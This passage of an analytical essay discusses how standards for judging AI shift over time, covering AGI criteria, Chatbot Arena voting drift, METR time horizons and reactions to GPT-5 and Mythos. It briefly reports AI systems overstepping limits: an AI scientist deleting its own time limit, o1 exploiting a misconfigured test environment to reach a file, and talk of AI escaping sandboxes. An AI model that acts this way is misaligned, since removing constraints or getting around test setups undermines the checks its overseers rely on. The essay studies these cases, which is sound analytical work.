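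Mathematics is a harder case. The demand for understanding is old. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), an essay from April, months before the Millennium results, opens with a line from Bill Thurston, who died in 2012: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." But old quotations can supply a precedent for almost any standard, so what mathematicians rewarded matters as well. The Clay Institute offered its prizes for verified solutions. Terence Tao, in a lecture last summer that McBurnett quotes, said that the culture of mathematics should put less emphasis on producing proofs and being first, which implies that it had emphasized them heavily. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that mathematicians widely regard formal, machine-checkable proof as a gold standard, and suggest that the flood of AI proofs may lead mathematicians to "articulate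 a new ideal". One mathematician, in a post carried by Planet Musings, complained that colleagues were now saying "en masse" that mathematics is about understanding, which the writer thought true but beside the point. Mathematicians did value understanding before 2026, but they gave it much more weight once machines could produce proofs.

The best protection against shifting standards is to state the criterion in advance, with its conditions. In September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the physicist David Deutsch whether a future model that solved quantum gravity and could explain its reasoning would count as generally intelligent. Deutsch said it would, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. The Decoder's *True general intelligence starts with having your own story* adds that the model would also have to explain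 why it chose that problem, because Deutsch thinks choosing one's own motives is central to human thought. Pagel recounts that in November 2026 the Stanford physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted a candidate theory of quantum gravity, which he had developed over months of close work with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If Deutsch says this doesn't qualify, he won't be changing his criterion, because a person worked on the theory throughout and the model didn't choose the problem.

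The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine* holds that computers will keep performing feats that seem to show thinking but will never think, because they do only what people know how to order them to do. This position is consistent, but no performance could change its verdict, so it is useless to anyone who needs to know when AI has reached a given level.

Under a contract that Microsoft and OpenAI revised in October 2025, an expert panel has to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached artificial general intelligence, Scientific American reported. The *Statement on Superintelligence* also depends on a shifting standard, because it uses the phrase "essentially all cognitive tasks". If people stop calling a task cognitive once a machine can do it, the machine will never seem to have done them all. A written list of tasks would help here too, though whoever writes it would have to accept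 that some of the tasks may turn out to be poor tests.

### Does danger stop looking dangerous?

Later in his essay, Alexander makes the same argument about danger, concluding that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it". He writes that in 2010 everyone could have said that a dangerous AI would lie to its users, act against its makers' wishes, edit its own code to gain power or hack its way out of a test. By 2024, AI systems had done something resembling each of these, and hardly anyone was afraid.

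Two of his examples come from that year. Sakana, a Japanese startup, built an "AI scientist" that ran into a time limit and removed the limit from its own code. In a hacking test, OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to retrieve a protected file, but the testers had made the file inaccessible by mistake. The model found a badly configured part of the system and used it to get the file.

Neither example tests the claim well, because calm was a reasonable response to both. The programmer Jimmy Koppel pointed out that Sakana's coding tool works by showing a language model an error and asking for a fix. The error was a timeout, so the model removed the time limit. A harmless program with that design would do the same, so by the equation above, the behavior is little reason for alarm. People who weren't alarmed may have been reasoning correctly rather than getting used to danger.

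By September 2026, Aaronson thought both of the old signs for panic had appeared. His reaction contradicts Alexander's "nothing", since he described a crescendo of "wonders and terrors" and said he had updated his views accordingly. But he also confirmed part of Alexander's prediction when he complained of a "neverending shell game" in which people say that of course AI can escape its sandbox, no one ever denied it, and they will reconsider when it does the next thing. Aaronson works on AI safety and is not a typical observer, and his essay doesn't show how many people argue this way. Still, at least some people stay frightened after a real system does what they feared.

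There are also reasons to expect "danger" to keep its meaning better than "intelligence" does. People have no motive of pride to deny that a machine is dangerous, although they may have a financial one. Understanding the cause of a harm doesn't remove it, so an engineer who knows exactly why a bridge is cracking has just as much reason to close it. Arguments about intelligence can also continue after everyone agrees on the facts. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that when researchers claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of general intelligence in an early frontier model, the dispute was largely over what counted as general intelligence. There would be much less room to dispute whether an AI system was dangerous after it had emptied a bank account.

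Red lines have to rely on warning signs that come before any harm, and these can be read in more than one way. OpenAI described o1's behavior as "benign", the kind of troubleshooting it expects of its models, but also said it reflected "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking", meaning the tendency to gather resources whatever the final goal. Both descriptions were fair. A rule that requires developers to stop when a model gets around its test environment would have to specify in advance whether a badly built environment counts. Otherwise someone will have to choose between the two descriptions afterward, when stopping is expensive.

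## Do people judge AI by a standard that rises with it?

Users often complain that an AI assistant has got worse. Sometimes they are right, because companies can change the model behind a product's name. But people would make the same complaint if the model hadn't changed and their standards had risen. A log of more than a million votes on AI answers now makes it nearly possible to separate these two explanations.

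### Helson's neutral point

The psychologist Harry Helson developed adaptation-level theory, a general account of how standards move, between the 1930s and the 1970s. It began as an explanation of color vision, and *Harry Helson's Adaptation-Level Theory, Happiness Treadmills, and Behavioral Economics* (Edwards, 2018) traces its spread through psychology and into economics. According to the theory, people judge a thing by its distance from their adaptation level, a reference point that feels neutral to them. Helson took this level to be the average of their past experiences.

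A plain average gives last year's dinner as much weight as last week's, which can't be quite right. Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic Adaptation*, give a widely used version in which recent experience counts for more:

$$A_t = a\,X_{t-1} + (1-a)\,A_{t-1}$$

Here $A_t$ is the adaptation level in period $t$, $X_{t-1}$ is the person's experience in the previous period, and $a$, a number between 0 and 1, is the speed of adaptation. In each period the adaptation level moves a fraction $a$ of the way toward the previous period's experience. The person reacts to the difference between the current experience and the adaptation level, $X_t - A_t$. Suppose that $a$ is 0.5 and that a salesman who is used to selling three encyclopedias a day sells five on Tuesday. He is pleased (+2). He sells twelve on Wednesday and four on Thursday. When he sells five again on Friday, he is slightly disappointed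 (−1).

The formula has known failures. Some single events matter for decades. Russian émigrés who lost their fortunes in 1917 felt poor for the rest of their lives, judging by their memoirs. An older objection is that people may change only their labels. Someone who has been lifting light weights may call a medium one "very heavy" without feeling it as any heavier. Likewise, a person who starts calling an AI's answers "bad" may only be using the word more freely.

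### A million votes on models that never changed

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type a prompt and read answers from two anonymous models. They vote that one answer is better, that the two are tied, or that both are bad, and only then see the models' names. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed the votes from May 2023 to August 2024, keeping the 1,260,967 in which both models were frozen, meaning that their versions were fixed. Some frozen models were dated releases, such as OpenAI's gpt-4-0314, and others had a single published set of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The votes covered 106 frozen models in 2,231 different pairs, so the researchers could follow the verdicts on the same two models from month to month.

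They describe a vote with a threshold. If the two answers seem to the voter to have quality $q_a$ and $q_b$, and $r$ is the lowest quality the voter will accept, then

$$\text{BothBad}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \max(q_a,q_b)<r\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The voter rejects both answers when even the better one falls short of $r$. Rejections of the same two models can rise because $r$ has gone up, or because voters read more closely and notice more flaws, which lowers $q$. Chen and colleagues call a voter "pickier" in either case. But rejections can also rise for reasons outside the voter, such as harder prompts, and much of the paper is an attempt to rule these out.

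When voters compared the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and the average share was 17.1%. By August 2024, the share was 17.8 points higher than in May 2023. The 17.8-point estimate comes from chaining together many overlapping pairs, because voters judged the typical pair over only about two months and cast 92% of the votes in 2024. A simpler comparison uses the fourteen pairs with at least fifty votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

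Voters could still tell which model was stronger, choosing it about two thirds of the time when they picked a winner. In 2024 this share had no trend (0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13), while rejections rose by 1.91 points a month. In the early months of the 2023 data, when there were few votes on a small set of models, the share fell by as much as 9.4 points and then partly recovered. The evidence that the ranking held steady therefore comes mostly from 2024.

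Meanwhile, the models on the site were getting much better. The researchers estimate that a model drawn from the battles of August 2024 would score about 78% against one drawn from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet the share of all battles in which voters rejected both answers rose slightly, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024.

### Was it really the voters?

The rise survived every check, though its size varied.

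| What Chen and colleagues compared | Rise in "both are bad" votes (points a month) |
|---|---|
| Same pair of models, all votes | 1.71 |
| The same, adjusting for the prompt's language, subject and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Easy, single-question English prompts only | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | 1.41 |
| Models with stable answer length only | 1.16 |
| Votes between one change to the voting page and the next | 1.03 |
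| Same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Same voter on the same pair | 2.30 |
| First recorded votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

Harder prompts are the most serious rival explanation, because people who learn what AI can do are likely to ask it for more. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes a substantial increase in hard prompts and coding prompts on the site by mid-2025. Some of that increase may be an artifact, because the site had switched to a classifier that catches more of the hard prompts. Judging by its test scores, the switch alone would raise the measured share by about a fifth. Chen and colleagues had difficulty labels that a single model had assigned to every prompt by the same criteria, and adjusting for them hardly changed the result.

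But the log doesn't contain the prompts, and two prompts with the same labels can differ a lot in difficulty. The researchers calculated that unrecorded features of the prompts would need to be 36 times as strongly related to the trend as the recorded ones to account for all of it. That figure depends on an assumed limit on how much of the voting can be explained by prompts, and under a much looser limit it drops to 2.7. The most direct check used only prompts that recur often on the site and found a similar rise of 1.61 points a month, but its standard error of 0.96 is too large to rule out no rise at all.

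A company can also change how it runs a frozen model, for instance by adding hidden instructions. Such changes would often affect the length of the answers, so the researchers looked separately at models whose answers stayed about the same length. Changes to the voting page are a weaker explanation, because rejections jumped no more at the eleven major changes than at the comparison dates the researchers picked.

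The same-voter results matter most because they rule out the possibility that skeptics replaced enthusiasts. They cover 24,508 voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month, although each "voter" is a network address that several people may share. Newcomers who arrived later were also harsher on their first recorded vote. Unless they were a different kind of person from earlier arrivals, they must have brought a higher standard from outside the site.

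The evidence that voters became pickier is good, but the evidence about the cause is much thinner. The average quality of the models on the site rose almost exactly in step with time (a correlation of 0.99), so the effect of better AI can't be separated from that of anything else that grew over the same months, such as boredom with chatbots. One test came close to an experiment. The site, not the visitor, chooses which models appear, so Chen and colleagues checked whether seeing a strong model in one battle made a voter harsher in the next. It didn't. They take this as a sign that the standard forms slowly, over many encounters, as adaptation-level theory predicts. The result also means that the only exposure to better AI that voters didn't choose had no measurable effect.

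The researchers propose a better experiment, in which people would see stronger or weaker AI and then all rate the same saved answers. They also acknowledge that Arena's visitors are self-selected, and that you can't tell from a vote whether someone's threshold has risen or they are reading more closely.

### Frozen models as a measuring stick

If verdicts on all models drift together, researchers can use old models to measure the drift. Suppose users reject 15% of a product's answers in January and 20% in April. If the rejection rate for two old, unchanged models also rises by five percentage points, the product has probably stayed the same rather than gotten worse.

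Chen and colleagues tested this remedy on the eighteen frozen models with the most usable data. For each model, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs without that model and subtracted it from the model's own results. Before the correction, seventeen of the eighteen seemed to be getting significantly worse, and the average trend was 1.40 points a month. Afterward, the average fell to 0.19, and only three still seemed to be getting significantly worse. The correction would work just as well if the shared drift came from harder prompts, so its success is not further proof that the voters had changed.

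They advise anyone who runs such a platform to keep some frozen models in the mix, and to report both raw and corrected figures because users' needs may really have grown. Saved answers to fixed prompts would be an even stricter standard. LMArena already anchors Arena's rankings by holding one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at a score of 1,114 whenever it recalculates them, but this fixes only the scale on which models are compared with one another and doesn't correct the "both are bad" votes.

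Officials who have to judge whether a new model crosses a legal limit could use this method by having evaluators rate old models alongside the new one. The old models would have to stay available, and companies sometimes retire them, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. Using saved answers or models with public weights avoids that problem.

### Harder to please, but less alarmed?

Being harder to please is different from being less alarmed. An Arena voter who rejects two answers thinks neither was good enough, but the vote doesn't show whether that person considers AI dangerous or wants a ban on superintelligence.

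Frederick and Loewenstein distinguish two ways of getting used to something, using the example of a prisoner in a seven-foot cell. If his neutral point shifts, the cell bothers him less, but he cares more about getting a nine-foot one. If he becomes desensitized, he stops caring about either. The Arena voters look more like the prisoner whose neutral point has shifted, since they rejected more answers but still noticed which was better. If alarm about AI works the same way, people could be calm about current models and still react strongly to a jump in capability.

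It is unclear whether alarm works the same way. In a 1974 experiment that Frederick and Loewenstein describe, people who had already been through a threatening experience rated a new situation as less threatening, and their skin showed less sign of stress. This suggests people can get used to threats. But residents near a new highway were as irritated by the noise after sixteen months as after four, and the share who said they would never adjust rose from 30% to 52%. The nearest parallel to AI may be progressive disease, in which patients face new losses before they have got used to the old ones. Their mood often keeps falling, perhaps because they adapt more slowly than the illness progresses.

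### A worked example

Suppose that alarm depends on the gap between a new model and people's reference point, as the four-step argument requires. Suppose also, for illustration, that a company releases a model every two months and that capability doubles every 3.6 months, the doubling time that the evaluation group METR estimates for the length of software task AI can complete. Each release is then 2/3.6 = 0.556 doublings above the last, or 1.47 times as capable, and capability grows about tenfold in a year (3.33 doublings).

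Between releases, people's reference point closes a share $a$ of the gap. If $g_n$ is the gap on the day of release $n$ and $s$ is the size of a step, then

$$g_{n+1}=(1-a)\,g_n+s$$

The gap stops growing when people close as much of it between releases as the next release adds. At that point $a\,g=s$, so the gap settles at $s/a$, which is 1.11 doublings when $a=0.5$ and 2.78 when $a=0.2$.

| Release | Month | Doublings above the start | Gap if $a=0.5$ | Gap if $a=0.2$ |
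|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.11 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.67 | 0.97 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 8 | 2.22 | 1.04 | 1.64 |
| 5 | 10 | 2.78 | 1.08 | 1.87 |
| 6 | 12 | 3.33 | 1.09 | 2.05 |

Suppose that people become alarmed when the gap reaches 1.5 doublings, and that a law sets a fixed line three doublings above the starting level. If $a$ is 0.5, people never become alarmed, although the sixth release crosses the line. If the company instead released the whole year's progress at once, the gap would be 3.33 doublings and people would become alarmed. They would also become alarmed under gradual release if they adapted more slowly. With $a=0.2$, this happens at the fourth release, four months before any model crosses the line.

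Whether the alarm sounds therefore depends on how fast capability grows relative to the speed of adaptation. Even with $a=0.5$, it would eventually sound if capability doubled in less than about 2.7 months.

It also matters whether people adapt to each release or to the passing of time. Suppose the company splits the same progress into monthly releases of half the size. If people close half the gap after every release, the gap settles at 0.56. If they close half of it every two months, regardless of the number of releases, it settles at 0.95. The weather studies couldn't separate time from encounters, but Arena provides limited evidence. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for how many votes a person had already cast, the same-voter rise fell only from 1.90 to 1.50 points a month, so most of it was associated with time rather than use of the site. But these voters were presumably also using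 AI elsewhere.

The model leaves out any fear that doesn't depend on comparison. Frederick and Loewenstein point out that an average pizza can still taste good, and they suggest adding a constant to the formula for things that are good or bad in themselves. A machine that could help someone make a biological weapon might be frightening in itself, even if it was only slightly better than the previous one. The more of people's alarm is of this kind, the less a shifting reference point can reduce it.

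### After August 2024

The votes that Chen and colleagues studied end just before September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. It was one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Later votes provide a rough test of the idea that pace matters. Gostev (2026), in *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, looked at Arena battles between the top 25 models. Voters rejected both answers about 17–20% of the time before reasoning models, about 12% after o1, and about 9% by early 2026.

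Over the same period, progress sped up. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability index. The best score on it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. If people kept adapting at the same speed, models would have pulled further ahead of the standard and voters would have rejected fewer answers, which is what happened to rejections.

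This doesn't show that standards stopped rising. Gostev followed a changing set of models, not fixed pairs, and thinks that users' expectations and prompts kept getting more demanding, in what he called "the battle of the expectation versus the model performance". On that reading, performance rose faster than expectations, but not equally in every field. The rejection rate for answers to math prompts started at about 25–27% and fell steeply, while the rate for expert questions in medicine, law and finance fell much less. A mathematician and a lawyer who both used the site throughout could reasonably disagree about whether AI had exceeded their expectations.

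## Why were some new AI models met with indifference and others with alarm?

Reactions to new AI models have not matched the size of the improvement. ChatGPT astonished people, though it was a modest technical step. OpenAI's first reasoning models brought much larger gains, but many news sites ignored the second one. In April 2026, financial authorities called urgent meetings about a model that the public couldn't use. If people's reference point had simply risen with each release, their reactions should have grown steadily weaker.

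People usually give one of five reasons when a new model is met with indifference: the step was small, expectations were too high, only specialists could see the gains, daily life hardly changed, or the product really was disappointing. Different reasons may fit different releases, and only the first is a straightforward case of a shifting baseline.

### Measuring the steps

The most widely used measure of AI progress over several years is the time horizon, which Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced at METR. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to a model. They fit a curve to the results:

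$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the model's success falls as tasks get longer. When $t=h$, the model succeeds half the time. The LessWrong user tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, but that it reached 80% success only on tasks of about 25 minutes. Those two figures make $\beta$ about 0.8, so GPT-5 should complete roughly 26% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not the time a model spends working. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that models usually finish several times faster than people do.

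The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and had reached 27 hours by November 2026. This works out to a doubling every 4.2 months, but the later figure comes from a newer and harder set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the 27-hour figure and estimates that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. The older horizons below come from *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, an article by the journalist Garrison Lovely in the newsletter Obsolete. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, whose author had expected the best model to reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026 and saw one reach 12 hours early in the year.

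| Release | Measured gain (time horizon) | Time since the last major release | Press verdict | Political response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | 9 to 36 seconds (GPT-3 to GPT-3.5) | 30 months after GPT-3, 10 after InstructGPT | Astonishment | Mostly came after GPT-4 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 36 seconds to 5 minutes | 4 months after ChatGPT | Astonishment, then alarm | Calls for a pause; President Biden's order on safety tests |
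| o1 and o3, September and December 2024 | 5 to 92 minutes (GPT-4 to o3) | 4 months after GPT-4o | Little coverage of o3; talk of a slowdown | No comparable alarm |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 110 to 137 minutes (Grok 4 to GPT-5) | 1 month after Grok 4 | Disappointment | White House adviser dismisses "Doomer narratives" |
| Mythos, April 2026 | From 12 hours (Opus 4.6) to an uncertain figure | 2 months after Opus 4.6 | Alarm about hacking | Urgent bank meetings, limits on access, voluntary testing |
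| Mathematical proofs, October–November 2026 | Up to 27 hours, but not on proofs | 1–2 months after GPT-6 Astra | Awe, and argument about what the proofs are worth | No known measure aimed at the proofs |

The gain for Mythos is uncertain because METR had too few long tasks. When it added the model to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The 27-hour figure in the last row comes from software and similar work, so it indicates only how capable AI was in general when the proofs appeared.

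All these figures are rough. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the doubling time changed by less than 10%. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) objects that calling a model a big leap or a small increment requires a scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, and that no such scale exists for AI. If that's right, nobody can say exactly how much alarm a release deserved. But we can still use the table to compare gains on the same measure, and people did not react more strongly to the larger ones.

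ChatGPT is the clearest exception to the small-steps explanation. Its horizon of 36 seconds was only four times that of GPT-3, and the model behind it improved on technology that was nearly a year old. But few members of the public had used that technology, so for most people the step was from nothing to a machine that could hold a conversation. The relevant step for public reactions is from the last model people tried, which may be much older than the last one released.

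### What was GPT-5 compared with?

The press soon called GPT-5 a disappointment. New Scientist wrote that its modest gains suggested progress was slowing, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was "hitting a wall". Lovely attributed the disappointment to people comparing GPT-5 with rivals that were only months old, whereas they had compared GPT-4 with much older technology.

| Compared with | Public release | Time horizon | GPT-5's horizon as a multiple |
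|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes | 1.2 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 1.5 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 27 |

A programmer who tried each new model would have found GPT-5 slightly better than the one before it, while a programmer returning after two years away would have found that it could do tasks 27 times as long as the last model they had used. Both would be right about the gain they saw, but only the second could easily see how far AI had come since 2023.

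Lovely's complaint doesn't apply to every critic. Alex Wilkins, who wrote the New Scientist article, did compare GPT-5 with GPT-4. Asked for evidence, he cited a test of general knowledge on which GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 86%, with GPT-5 only a few points higher, and a coding test on which the three scored 0%, 67% and 93.4%. But scores on these tests can't exceed 100%, so no model could gain another 67 points on the coding test, and GPT-5 had removed four fifths of GPT-4's remaining errors. On SWE-Bench Verified, a harder test made from real programming problems, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.8% and GPT-5 solved 65%.

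The horizon rose 33-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 27-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Lovely took the smaller increase as a sign of a relative slowdown, but the second step took 29 months instead of 34, so the horizon was doubling slightly faster (every 6.1 months instead of every 6.7).

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives the critics a better argument. Fithian reanalyzed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The rise from GPT-4's time horizon of 5 minutes to GPT-5's 137 minutes covered most of that easy range. If we ignore gains between 2 and 30 minutes as a rough correction, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 contains 3.7 doublings and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 only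 2.2. So people who felt that the second leap was smaller may have been right, but progress was far from stalling.

High expectations made the verdict on GPT-5 worse. Sam Altman had said that the model scared him and compared it to having a PhD advisor on any topic. Unlike Helson's adaptation level, a standard set by a promise can be higher than anything people have used, so the product may disappoint even those who aren't used to powerful AI. The name also mattered. Lovely argues that OpenAI could have called o3 "GPT-5" in December 2024 and that it would probably have seemed worthier of the name. The same progress would then have looked like a leap followed by a small update.

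The launch itself gave users reasons to complain. OpenAI withdrew its older models without warning, technical bugs appeared, and people couldn't tell which model was answering them. Altman told journalists that business demand doubled after the release, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. If he was right, many paying customers disagreed with the critics.

The disappointment quickly reached Washington. Two days after GPT-5's release David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Lovely notes that Trump soon decided to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China. That sequence is weak evidence that GPT-5 changed policy, because the administration had opposed AI regulation since its first day in office and may just have welcomed a new argument for what it already wanted.

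### Gains that few people can see

Lovely had given a broader explanation in January 2025 in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, arguing that AI was now improving mostly on things most people never ask it to do. In June 2023, the best model scored barely above chance on the hardest set of PhD-level science questions. In September 2024, o1 beat the human experts on them, and three months later o3 did better still. Over about a year, the best score on SWE-Bench Verified rose from 4.4% to about 72%. Someone who used a chatbot to write emails would have noticed none of this, but would still have seen the chatbot make silly mistakes, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry".

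This explanation differs from habituation because people who never saw the improvement can't have got used to it, and may still be shocked when they find out. The remedy also differs, since slower releases wouldn't help but a demonstration in terms that people understand might.

It's harder to show that o3 got little attention because most people couldn't see its gains. Lovely noted that many mainstream sites didn't mention the model in the weeks after its announcement, while headlines elsewhere suggested a slowdown. But OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, just before the holidays, and the public couldn't use it until April 2025, so reporters had test scores but no product to try. The timing and lack of access alone might have kept coverage down, even if the gains had been in something everyone does.

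The mathematical results are a more extreme case, since almost nobody can follow them, yet they made a strong impression on mathematicians and computer scientists. The fame of the problems probably helped. A reader who doesn't know what the Riemann hypothesis says can understand that people failed to prove it for more than a century and a half and that it carried a million-dollar prize. Test scores on graduate science questions have no such history, so a newspaper has to explain both the result and why it matters.

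Outside those professions, interest may have been much lower. In September 2026, after OpenAI solved the Millennium problem on fluid flow, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) wondered in *When will average people feel AI's impact?* what percentage of Americans would care. Lambert had just spent a few weeks away from work and found AI easy to ignore. He wrote that it had barely touched family, food, transport or entertainment and was still "a rounding error in everyday life". Earlier industrial revolutions gave people cheaper clothes, indoor plumbing and better lighting, whereas a patient who receives a new drug from the family doctor may never learn that AI helped to find it.

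The lack of change in daily life would explain indifference to a proof about fluids, but it explains political attitudes less well. The people Lambert met had a "plethora of takes on data centers", and many brought up that summer's incident between OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face without knowing what to make of it. People can resent AI because they see few benefits from it. Lambert expects a backlash, which would be a problem for the AI industry but could make a prohibition more popular.

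### When disappointment is accurate

Some people are unimpressed by a new model because it doesn't do their work well. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while most jobs depend on context, other people and judgment. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks.

In late 2026, Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though two of them topped Epoch's own capability index. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

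In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap between AI's benchmark results and its performance at work. OpenAI and Google had published data on the tasks that AI completes inside the two companies, and Naam estimated METR-style horizons for the same models from their benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The estimates are extrapolations, and some of the internal tasks that AI failed may have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. Even if the true gap is a tenth as large, an office worker who reads about 27-hour tasks and then watches a model mishandle a short one has good reason to be skeptical.

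This person's reaction isn't normalization, because they haven't forgotten what AI used to be like or raised their standard as AI improved. But their disappointment can mislead people into assuming the model will disappoint at other tasks too, when a model that can't plan a useful research project may still be very good at breaking into computers.

### Why did Mythos alarm governments?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access only to selected companies and agencies, so they could fix their systems first. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) also reported that the Bank of Canada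 met major lenders the same week and that the Bank of England planned to do the same.

Under the explanations so far, Mythos should have caused little reaction. Its predecessor was two months old, only specialists could judge what it did, and it changed nobody's daily life. Larger gains had not produced a reaction like this either. The best time horizon rose about twelvefold between March 2025 and February 2026, but that mostly affected people who already followed AI. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described the mood among those who watched METR's chart as going "from feverish to panicked".

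The most important difference is that Mythos posed a specific danger that officials had the job of dealing with, whereas nobody has a comparable job when an AI proves a theorem. A finance minister can't tell from a twelve-hour time horizon what might go wrong. In one of Anthropic's tests, by contrast, Mythos compromised a browser so that a hacker's website could read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. Banks already have examiners, security teams and rules on operational risk, so Bessent and Powell knew whom to call.

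Anthropic's decision to hold the model back also made the warning more credible, because the company gave up sales. Altman had said that GPT-5 scared him and then released it to everyone. The limited release also forced governments to take a position, because somebody had to decide which companies and countries would get access.

Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) quoted a source who said that one planned framework for testing models was in the works before Mythos. But the change in direction was remarkable for this administration. In Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026), Kevin Hassett, Trump's top economic adviser, described a process in which developers would have to prove models safe before releasing them to the public, "just like an FDA drug".

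The order Trump signed on June 2 was much weaker. Companies may voluntarily submit their most powerful models for review up to 30 days before release, and Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that lobbying had cut the period from 90 days. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) compares the order with the mandatory version Trump revoked in January 2025. The law firm Paul Weiss notes that the government has yet to write the tests that will determine which models the order covers, and that it may classify those tests. If it does, officials could raise the threshold as models improve without the public knowing.

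Ten days after the order, the administration barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5. In response, Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, and the government lifted the restriction later that month.

These reversals look more like confusion than habituation. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched what Mythos could do by early May, so the ability was no longer exceptional. If officials had got used to it that quickly, we would expect them to leave the next models alone. Instead, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 in late June, reportedly at the government's request. Fable 5 was released to the public on July 1, but Anthropic says it has stronger safeguards than Mythos 5, so its release doesn't show that anyone had become less concerned.

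For a ban on superintelligence, what governments chose to control matters more. They addressed hacking, foreign access and the weeks just before release. Chatham House observes that restrictions at that stage don't slow the development of more powerful models. When a specific danger gets officials to act, they tend to address only that danger. They could fix every weakness Mythos found without limiting how capable the next model may be.

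### The reception wasn't always muted

The idea that the public is indifferent to each AI advance relies on a selective list of examples. Semafor's *AI keeps pushing intelligence boundaries* (2025), summarizing Béchard's essay, lists GPT-4's top score on the US bar exam alongside the Turing test result that barely made the news. Even if the public ignored the exam score, GPT-4 itself caused more alarm than any model before it. Soon after its release, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began warning publicly of a risk to human existence, Elon Musk and others called for a six-month pause in frontier research, and hundreds of researchers signed a statement about the risk of extinction.

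GPT-5 is also an awkward example of indifference. It was probably the most anticipated AI release up to that time, and the press covered it at length. Its critics were disappointed rather than indifferent. People who expect a great deal from the next model can be let down by it because they still think AI is important.

Lovely's article on GPT-5 also predicted that another "GPT-4 moment" was unlikely until AI could automate AI research, because rivals now release better models almost every month and people compare each one with the last. That prediction hasn't held up well. Mythos arrived eight months later, and officials responded faster and more concretely than they had to GPT-4, although it wasn't a repeat of GPT-4 for the general public, who couldn't try it.

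By the summer of 2026, some critics were complaining that AI was getting too much attention. In *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな* (roughly, "Is 'superintelligence' near? Don't be fooled by AI companies' hype"), Gebru and Bender (2026) wrote that the media had heavily covered AI's feats in hacking and mathematics. They thought the coverage was overblown because the hacking incidents were really due to poor security and the mathematics was less original than it looked. The proofs of the following months make their claim about mathematics hard to defend, but their complaint is still evidence that the press was paying attention.

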